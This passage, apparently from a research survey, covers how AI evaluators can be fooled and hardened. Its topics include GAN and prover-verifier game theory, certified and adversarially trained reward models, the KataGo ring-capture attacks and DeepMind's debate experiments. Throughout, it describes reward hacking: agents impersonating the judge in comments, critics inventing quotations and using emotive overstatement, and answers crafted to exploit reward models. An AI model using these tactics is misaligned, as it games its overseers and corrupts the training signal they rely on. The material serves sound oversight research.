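A generator that only reproduces memorised photographs can get nearly the same average score as real photographs from every discriminator below a given size. Suppose it memorises 4.5 million real photographs drawn at random and outputs each equally often. Suppose also that each discriminator fits in 32,000 bits, like a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, and gives scores from 0 to 1. For any one discriminator, the chance that its average score on the memorised photographs differs by more than 0.05 from its average on all real photographs is at most 2*e*^(−22,500). There are 2^32,000 such discriminators,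 or about *e*^22,181, so almost certainly none of them has a gap that large.

Arora and colleagues proved a version for networks with continuous weights, provided that the weights are bounded and small changes to them have a limited effect on the output. The number of images the generator needs then grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. More real photographs don't help the discriminator, because its size is the limit.

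The result matters less for large evaluators with a narrow task. For a discriminator with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, the same argument gives a collection of about 18 trillion images, more than any generator could plausibly memorise. The argument also assumes that the discriminator judges one image at a time. Someone who drew 2,500 images from the smaller collection would have about an even chance of finding an exact repeat.

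A second limit comes from cryptography, and a larger discriminator doesn't remove it. Sitan Chen, Jerry Li, Yuanzhi Li and Raghu Meka proved in 2022 that, for a large family of target distributions, a generator of modest size can pass every discriminator of polynomial size and limited steepness even though its output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance. Their theorem assumes that there exist cryptographic generators that stretch a short random seed into a longer string, where each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

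Suppose a generator stretches 100 random bits into 1,000. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it misses nearly all of them. Yet an efficient discriminator may fail to distinguish its output from truly random strings, even with unlimited examples and perfect training. The theorem shows only that such generators exist, and ordinary training may never find one. Still, an evaluator's failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially if the agent is good at hiding structure.

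Finding an equilibrium may also take too long. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding even an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete for general smooth functions with linear constraints. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one. They also proved, without any unproved assumption, that an algorithm that can only query the function's values and slopes sometimes needs exponentially many queries. The number is exponential in at least one of the accuracy required, the steepness of the function, how quickly its slope changes and the number of variables.

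Training a single network is easier in this respect, because gradient descent takes a reasonable number of steps to reach a point where the slope is nearly zero. However, the hardness result is about the worst case, and its proof uses constraints that tie one player's permitted choices to the other's, which an ordinary training game doesn't have. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for the problems it covers, but a particular game between an agent and an evaluator may still be easy.

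### Who commits first

GANs reward resemblance to real examples, so an evaluator that has to check claims needs a different game. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one. The verifier gets a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover gets a reward for making the verifier say yes, even when the correct answer is no. The hope is that training will teach them a method of proof that nobody specified in advance.

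In this game, a player commits by fixing its network's weights. The following results assume that both players commit before they see the question, because a verifier that knew the question beforehand could commit to the right answer and never learn to check anything.

| Who commits first | What the equilibria look like |
|---|---|
| Prover | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Neither | Some equilibria are good, but in others the verifier ignores the prover |
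| Verifier | Every equilibrium is a complete and sound method of proof |

Suppose the prover goes first and half of the correct answers are yes. If its messages reveal the answer, the verifier says yes with, say, 99% probability when yes is correct and 1% when it isn't. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of yes, so it averages about 2.3. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier says yes half the time and the loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does better by sending messages that reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

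When neither player goes first, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the prover sends useless messages and the verifier ignores all messages. The prover gains nothing by sending useful messages that will be ignored, and the verifier gains nothing by paying attention to useless ones.

A verifier that commits first can require evidence. In one experiment, it had to determine whether an image made up of a 10-by-10 grid of squares contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the image. If it commits to answering yes only when the prover directs it to a blue plus sign, the prover's best response is to give the true location whenever there is one. The theorem assumes that there is a verifier that never wrongly answers yes, and that some prover can always convince it when the correct answer is yes.

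Anil and colleagues also proved that ordinary gradient descent finds the good equilibrium in a very small game, even when neither player goes first. When the correct answer is no, the game's rules prevent the prover from sending the one message that proves a yes. The verifier only has to learn which message that is, so the proof is far from covering essays or computer programs.

Accuracy during training is a poor measure of success in such games. A verifier can score well by relying on an accidental pattern in its current prover's messages, and it will fail as soon as that pattern disappears. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier, then kept training the prover against it and separately optimised the messages directly to make it output yes. In the plus-sign task, every yes from the frozen verifier was right against the retrained prover, and 99% were right against the optimised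 messages. It also output yes in every case where yes was the correct answer. When a verifier had trained with a fully cooperative prover, none of its yes answers were right in either test. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that hard-to-find false proofs might still exist.

A verifier that leads should learn more slowly than the prover, which complicates the idea of keeping an evaluator ahead by training it faster. In the theory of learning rates, the faster player acts as the follower because it has time to respond to each version of the slower one. Training a discriminator faster than its generator therefore makes the generator the leader. When the prover learns faster than the verifier, the verifier's updates reflect the prover's full response to each rule the verifier adopts. Different speeds are enough in a zero-sum game, but if the players' interests partly coincide, the verifier's update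 also needs a term that predicts how the prover will respond.

Bricman's future exploitation fits this theory well because it would adjust the evaluator based on how the agent is likely to respond. The requirement that the evaluator never fall behind is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a prover that learns faster than the verifier has time to exploit each version of the verifier before it changes. Under Bricman's fifth assumption, one such opportunity could be catastrophic.

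### A correction to the theorem

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found that the 2021 theorem depends heavily on perfect soundness, meaning that the verifier never accepts a false claim. Under that condition, interactive proofs can establish only claims in NP, the ones that have short written proofs. They can prove more if the verifier is allowed a small chance of error. But once the verifier may randomise and make errors, an equilibrium need not correspond to a valid proof, nor a valid proof to an equilibrium.

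In their counterexample, the prover has to show that a number from 0 to 3 is odd, and it has three available strategies for choosing its message. With probability 5/8 the verifier accepts only messages 1 and 2, and otherwise it accepts only messages 0 and 1. An honest prover sends 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. Odd numbers then always pass, and no available strategy gets an even number accepted with probability above 5/8, so this is a valid proof system. But it isn't an equilibrium, because when the number is 2, the prover can raise the chance of wrongful acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead of 0.

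An equilibrium can also fail to be a valid proof because the original verifier minimises its average loss. If one question is much more common than the others, the verifier may lose accuracy on the rare ones.

Hammond and Adam-Day change the game so that the players exchange messages over several rounds and their losses depend on the verifier's worst error instead of its average error. They prove that the valid proof systems are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier leads. The result covers everything that interactive proofs can establish, up to PSPACE. Their standard of validity is fairly weak, since it requires only that the verifier's rates of rejecting true claims and accepting false ones add up to less than 1. A verifier that accepted true claims 60% of the time and false ones 55% of the time would qualify. About 3,700 independent runs would bring both errors below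 1%.

Training for the worst case is hard because a finite set of examples may not contain it. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which low average error also implies low worst-case error, but these hold only for sufficiently regular problems. Another option is to add a third player that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst. In their experiments, Hammond and Adam-Day used simpler training methods than the theory calls for.

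Their larger experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. For each of 4,877 programming problems, they took two human solutions and put a subtle bug in one. The median bug was an edit of only seven characters. They then trained both models over eight rounds.

Every protocol, including debate, did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The new protocol and a version of it with two provers improved accuracy by around 11%. To estimate worst-case performance, the researchers ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems the verifier got wrong all ten times. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the version with two provers did best.

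The lone verifier was weak partly because training kept only the runs where it had guessed right, which worsened its early reluctance to accept programs. When the researchers replaced some guesses with the correct labels, the lone verifier became much more accurate. Worst-case performance also improved for every protocol, and debate did particularly well. Some of the apparent benefit of interaction is therefore due to ground truth.

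### Joint training in practice

Full language models can also train against each other. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), two models with separate weights learn at the same time. The attacker rewrites requests to provoke bad responses, and the defender learns to answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. The resulting defender was more helpful and harder to attack than earlier defended models.

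Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for confusing the defender about which requests are harmful. They avoided a zero-sum game, in which the attacker earns whatever the defender loses, because the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish, which would give the defender little useful practice. A league whose players have strictly opposed interests, like the one Bricman described, could run into the same problem.

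They also argue that their game has a unique equilibrium, because the KL penalties give each player a single best strategy if it can set the probability of every possible response separately. A neural network can't do this. Also, in their argument the defender's response can depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the actual defender receives only the rewritten version. The evaluator is a third language model that judges the responses and doesn't learn during the game, so any errors it makes persist.

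In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained an evaluator alongside an agent that plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing what comes next. A fixed reward for harmony had taught the agent to repeat a few simple chords, which fit almost anything but are dull to play with. A KL penalty wasn't enough to prevent this, so they added a discriminator that learned to tell the agent's chords from those in a collection of existing music, and they rewarded the agent for chords that seemed to belong to the collection.

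The discriminator could easily have become too strong for the agent to learn from, so the researchers slowed it down. For the first 200 steps, they updated it once for every five updates to the agent. After that, they updated it only when the average reward it had recently given the agent was above 1.0. A reward of 1.0 means the discriminator rated the chords about 63% likely to come from the collection. The researchers tested the system on recorded melodies, with a second AI playing the melody, and with 12 expert musicians. Its chords were more varied and harmonically coherent than those of a system trained without the discriminator, and it adapted faster. The musicians also felt more in control when playing with it.

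Under this schedule, the evaluator improves only after the agent has begun to fool it, whereas in Bricman's league the evaluator must improve before that happens. The agent's brief lead did no harm in music, where the worst result was some unconvincing chords and the discriminator could catch up using its collection of real examples. A developer who thought a brief lead could be dangerous would have to confine the agent during this kind of training or use feedback like the Wasserstein critic's, which stays useful when the evaluator is far ahead.

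## Certified and adversarially hardened evaluators

Joint training prepares an evaluator for the opponents it trains against, but not necessarily for others. For broader protection, a developer can seek a certificate, which proves that a certain kind of change to an input won't move the evaluator's score by much. The developer can instead search for inputs that fool the evaluator and train it on them, which can address many more kinds of failure but provides no guarantee.

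### A certificate worked by hand

Suppose a tiny reward model reads two measurements of an answer, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5. Its first layer computes

*h*₁ = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and *h*₂ = 2*x*₂ − *x*₁

It then replaces any negative result with zero, a step called a ReLU, and adds the two numbers. Here *h*₁ is 1.5 and *h*₂ is 0, so the score is 1.5.

If an opponent can shift each measurement by up to 0.1, a method called interval bound propagation carries the whole range of possible values through the network, one step at a time.

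| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *h*₁ | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| *h*₂ | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| *h*₁ after the ReLU | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| *h*₂ after the ReLU | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The value of *h*₁ is lowest when *x*₁ is lowest and *x*₂ is highest, because raising *x*₂ lowers *h*₁. The score stays between 1.2 and 2.1 whatever the opponent does within the limit. If the pass mark is 1, the answer is certain to pass, and we know this without testing any of the infinitely many altered versions.

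The true range is narrower, from 1.35 to 1.8. The method takes the worst case for each quantity separately, but *h*₁ is highest when *x*₂ is 0.4 and *h*₂ is highest when *x*₂ is 0.6, so they cannot both be at their highest at once. If the pass mark were 2, the certificate could not rule out a pass, although no permitted change would produce one. The gap between the computed and true ranges tends to grow with every layer, so the bounds for a deep network can become too wide to use.

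Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. The developer adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common verdict. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if one of two verdicts wins with probability *p*, under noise of standard deviation σ, the majority verdict can't change for any shift shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This distance is the certified radius. At *p* = 0.99, it is 2.33σ. The developer has to estimate *p* by sampling, which limits the radius in practice. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same verdict, the developer can be 99.9% confident of a radius of about 2.5σ. Doubling it would take more than ten million copies, again without a single exception. Stronger noise also widens the radius, but it makes the input harder to judge.

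### Answers outside the certified range

If the agent submits an answer with *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 0, the tiny reward model gives it a 10, and the certificate for the original answer doesn't apply. Certifying robustness to small changes makes sense in image recognition, where an attacker may want a picture that still looks like a stop sign to people. But an agent in training can submit anything, and the refusals that fooled Liu and colleagues' judges differed from good essays by more than a few words.

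A stable score can still be wrong. A reward model that gave every answer a 7 would be certified stable for all possible inputs, but it couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Certifying against errors in the reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) applies the idea of a certified radius to the reward model's parameters instead of the agent's answers. Its method, SignCert-PO, concerns the sign of an answer's advantage, *A*, which is the answer's score minus the average score for a group of answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely when *A* is positive and less likely when it is negative, so an error that flips the sign reinforces a bad answer or discourages a good one.

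The radius measures how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped. Most reward models turn an answer into a list of numbers, its features *h*, and then compute the score with one final linear layer. If only that layer can change, the radius is

Δ = |*A*| / ‖*h* − *h̄*‖

where *h̄* is the average of the group's features and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The proof is short. Changing the layer's weights by a vector *v* changes the advantage by at most the length of *v* times ‖*h* − *h̄*‖, so a change shorter than Δ can't cancel *A*.

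Suppose one answer scores 0.4 above the group's average and another scores 0.1 above it, and both have features at a distance of 2 from the average. Their radii (Δ) are 0.2 and 0.05. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the second falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so training discourages the second answer. The algorithm sets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of answers have the sign of their advantage reversed. That share was 40% in one set of tests.

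Ono and colleagues tested the method on agents with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using a stronger model as the gold standard. On a summarisation task, the smallest agent's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for the same algorithm without the reweighting. With another agent of 1.5 billion parameters, the method made little difference (66.0% against 66.9%), and a rival method reached 78.3%. The researchers chose each method's settings using its gold-standard results, which a developer without a gold standard couldn't do. When they made the KL penalty very small, quality collapsed with or without the certificate.

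The guarantee covers only changes to the final layer, so it misses errors in the features. Ono and colleagues tried to approximate a radius for all the parameters, but ran out of memory even with relatively small reward models. The final-layer radius did predict fairly well which signs would stay the same under random changes to the whole model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. It is therefore a useful indicator beyond the final layer, though not a guarantee. Extending the guarantee to general reward models with reasonable computing resources remains an open problem.

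### Finding failures and training on them

Adversarial training gives up the guarantee and looks for actual failures, including ones far from any normal answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with a method called Adv-RM. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model, the target, rates highly and a second one rates badly. If the target's score *R*₁ is above its average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the attacker earns

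*R*₁ − λ*R*₂

where *R*₂ is the second model's score and λ is between 8 and 12. An answer that doesn't clear the threshold earns less than any that does. The large λ pushes the attacker towards answers that the second model considers terrible, instead of ones that both models like to different degrees.

The researchers attacked three of the top reward models on a public benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher than the ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one.

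| Reward model | Parameters | Success rate | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 100% | Answers that just repeat the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | 79% | Answers with no punctuation |

The attacker had only 8 billion parameters. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded at most 20% of the time. AI judges sometimes missed the problem too. Meta's Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model.

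To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to its training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, their attack stopped working. Agents could then train for two to three times as many steps before their work got worse. Their best work was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was stability. The process used 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 for standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

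Adv-RM closely resembles Bricman's contrastive dreaming, but its second reward model provides a limited check on whether a top-scoring answer deserves its score. Disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation for the attacker's answers (−0.70), where disagreement was much larger. Strong disagreement is therefore good evidence that an answer is bad. But the method can't find a mistake that both models make, because they don't disagree.

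### Defences that miss other attacks

Bukharin and colleagues showed that their hardened models resist more attacks of the same kind. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. It studied reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, all of which score texts. An attack on a reward model usually makes small edits to a rejected answer until that answer outscores the better one. The attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits and try 256 versions in each.

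These are the success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, before and after training that combined several defences:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and shuffled words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the reward model's internals | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Word swaps suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| An unrelated sentence added to a good answer | 2.3% | 0.03% |

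For the added sentence, success means any increase in the score. Training on one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. For example, training against swaps guided by the model's internals cut the success rate of those swaps to 68.3%, but swaps suggested by a language model still worked 97.0% of the time, though they took about 76 edits on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method gave perfect robustness against any attack, and they warn that a scorer can look much safer than it is if the attacker gets only a small budget. Still, the hardened reward models were better for training. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred the resulting agent's answers 46.3% of the time and those of an agent trained with the ordinary reward model 42.6% of the time.

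Another option is to keep the reward model fixed and train a separate network to catch answers that exploit it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an "Auditor" against a "Hacker". The Hacker writes answers that score highly with the reward model while avoiding detection. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. It continues to train on old exploits that it still misses, much like past exploitation in an oversight league.

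The Auditor then stays fixed while a new agent trains, and the agent's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate. If the estimate is 0.2 and the power is 2, the agent keeps only 4% of the reward. At 0.9, it keeps 81%. These are the results for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Coding tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 3.8% |
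| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did better than a reward model retrained on the same exploits. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring answers, half of them exploits, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's averaged 0.89 and 0.21. So the reward model's activations contained information that its score left out. But Auditors trained only on flattery or padded answers were barely better than chance at spotting cheating in code.

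Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can safely stay fixed because it has already faced a Hacker that was trying to evade it, and ordinary training puts less pressure on it. The same reasoning would apply to any evaluator that has beaten a long series of attackers. Games are a good place to test this reasoning because they have a clear winner.

### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaStar in a league to keep it from cycling between strategies. The league's three main agents played against themselves and past players, with more matches against the opponents that beat them most often. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900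 players.

In a smaller experiment, self-play alone gave an average win rate of 46% against whichever past version was hardest to beat. Adding past opponents raised this to about 70%. DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

AlphaStar played there anonymously, so its opponents couldn't study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues note that the results therefore don't directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who kept looking for a weakness.

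### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to find weaknesses in a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

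Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule that forbids passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Like a proof, the rule makes that way of losing impossible. But it didn't remove any other weakness, and a second adversary soon found one. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

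The second adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much the program searches before it plays. At ten million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Yet it loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so here too no single scale of ability fits the results. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

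KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the program beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without search, according to *Early adversarial training*. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network KataGo uses.

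| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| The same program, another adversary | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on known positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

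The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the adversary that had won 65% of games won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The separately trained adversary that had won 81% of games against the nine-round program won 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

The nine-round experiment is the closest of these to an oversight league. The program trained against the newest adversary, and its training data still included games against all the earlier ones. The final program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had already faced. But the separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the program's training computation to beat it at 512 visits. It used another ring of stones, with a different shape. People see little difference between these rings and can defend against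 all of them, but what the program learned about one didn't carry over well to the next.

A full league of adversaries might work better. The nine rounds used a single line of adversaries, whereas AlphaStar's league had several kinds of exploiter and restarted them regularly to make them more varied. Both Go papers suggest training against a population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Faster ways to find attacks would therefore let a defender train on many more of them.

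### What an unsuccessful attack is worth

A few lines of code can play Nim with a proof that the strategy is optimal against every opponent. KataGo plays Go, a far harder game, at a superhuman level without such a proof, and its users had seen no sign of the ring trick in about three years of public use. That record was evidence only about ordinary opponents, who weren't training against it. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that the method used didn't find a weakness within its budget.

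Certificates are hard to apply to Go because it has no obvious set of small changes to certify against. Tseng and colleagues instead use other standards, including that the program shouldn't make losing blunders a person would avoid, and that training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computation.

A developer could apply the second standard to a reward model by training new attackers against it and recording how much computation they need to fool it. If the agent's own training came close to that amount, the developer would have reason to stop training or harden the reward model again. But the measured amount is only an upper limit, since a better attack might need less. An agent may also find a flaw without spending its whole training run looking for one. In Go, attackers sometimes needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, even after nine rounds of hardening.

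## What happens when models are trained or tested against weaker judges

Certificates and hardening prepare an evaluator before the agent trains against it, while debate gives the evaluator help during training from a critic that can learn alongside the agent. Early attempts to train language models as debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported an improvement on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, where debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a test in which the agent wrote its own solutions and a weaker model judged them.

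### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which means training with an AI judge. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

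| Version | What happens | Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Alice solves the problem | Share of the judge's votes | 72.6% |
| Debate | Alice solves it, then Bob criticises her solution | Share of the judge's votes | 74.7% |
| Answer-checked | Alice solves the problem | 1 if her answer is right, otherwise 0 | 77.3% |

The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to her, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. One model played both Alice and Bob, and neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's private reasoning. Only the answer-checked version used the known answers for training. In the other two, the researchers used them only to measure the results of training on the judge's rewards.

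Debate's peak was 2.1 percentage points above the baseline's, and the answer-checked peak was 4.7 points above, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. These figures come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one answer-checked run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but concede this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

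The two-point gain is modest, and what happened after the peak matters more. In the baseline, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas under debate accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one the developer has to stop at the right moment.

The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones, it still judges 74 of the 100 solutions correctly, but the coefficient falls to 0.29. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed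 stable for much longer under debate.

Slower learning, rather than the critic, may have delayed some of the hacking. For stability, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice.

### What the agent learned without a critic

In the baseline, Alice learned to add comments to her solutions that impersonated the judge or an imaginary Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

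The trick spread easily because it works on any problem, whereas each piece of mathematics helps with only some. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the answer-checked agent did much worse on new problems, while the baseline agent's ability to get favourable judgements carried over better. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect an agent's behaviour on many others.

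Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge a pair of solutions and asking which was better led to faster hacking, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Asking Alice for short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy then fell faster than in the baseline.

Under debate, Alice didn't develop the impersonation trick, but she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, though this seldom won him a majority of the votes.

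### The critic's advantage

Bob also had an advantage. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his critiques, they grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long replies. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They think Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes. He can tailor his attack to it, while she has to write a solution that will survive any attack he chooses.

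In the checking game, Bob, the evaluator, moves second, so he can pick the check that catches Alice's particular fake. But if the judge can be fooled, there may also be a persuasive false criticism of every correct solution. Once Bob can find those criticisms, he wins whether Alice is right or wrong, and her reward no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though Bob could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy held up at all three limits, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The design therefore gave the evaluator an ally but removed part of that ally's advantage. The researchers think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless some rule restrains them.

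A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit like this could let some wrong solutions pass. The right limit also depends on the judge and the task. A developer with no answer key would notice if Bob won every debate, but might not notice that a limit was slightly too loose or too tight.

Even with the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because conceding earned him no reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a critic who lies, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They are less comfortable with Bob's emphatic style, which suggests that he was winning partly by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

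A separate experiment suggests that Bob's difficulty persuading the judge held him back more than a lack of knowledge did. He learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

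Kenton and colleagues believe that, as models become more capable, debate has a better chance of working than alternatives such as updating the reward model during training. Debate uses the agent's own ability to help the judge, so the help improves as the agent does. This is attractive because a developer wouldn't need a separate source of expertise to keep up. But the critic also gets better at misleading the judge, and a frozen judge gets no better at telling an accurate criticism from a misleading one. The claim about scaling is still a conjecture, because the experiment compared debate with an unassisted judge and didn't test it against a reward model that keeps learning.

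### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge faster than the ordinary one. Adding a critic delayed the hacking, and letting Alice write a rebuttal as well delayed it further. The rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge, but with the weakened judge it brought final accuracy close to what the ordinary judge had achieved with a critic alone.

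The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy results. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem when arguing before the handicapped judge. Alice responded in her rebuttals with capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides, perhaps because the rebuttal gave it a reason to doubt Bob.

The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it close to its usual peak, with or without a critic. An instruction is a mild form of misalignment, though, and a model that had learned to mislead its judge in earlier training might be harder to change.

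### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent study that also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, solutions became more accurate during training, but the critic also exploited the judge more. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call a solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

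Accuracy can still improve under such a judge, because training compares solutions with one another. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions earn twice the average reward of wrong ones. The training signal disappears only when the critic wins equally often against correct and wrong solutions.

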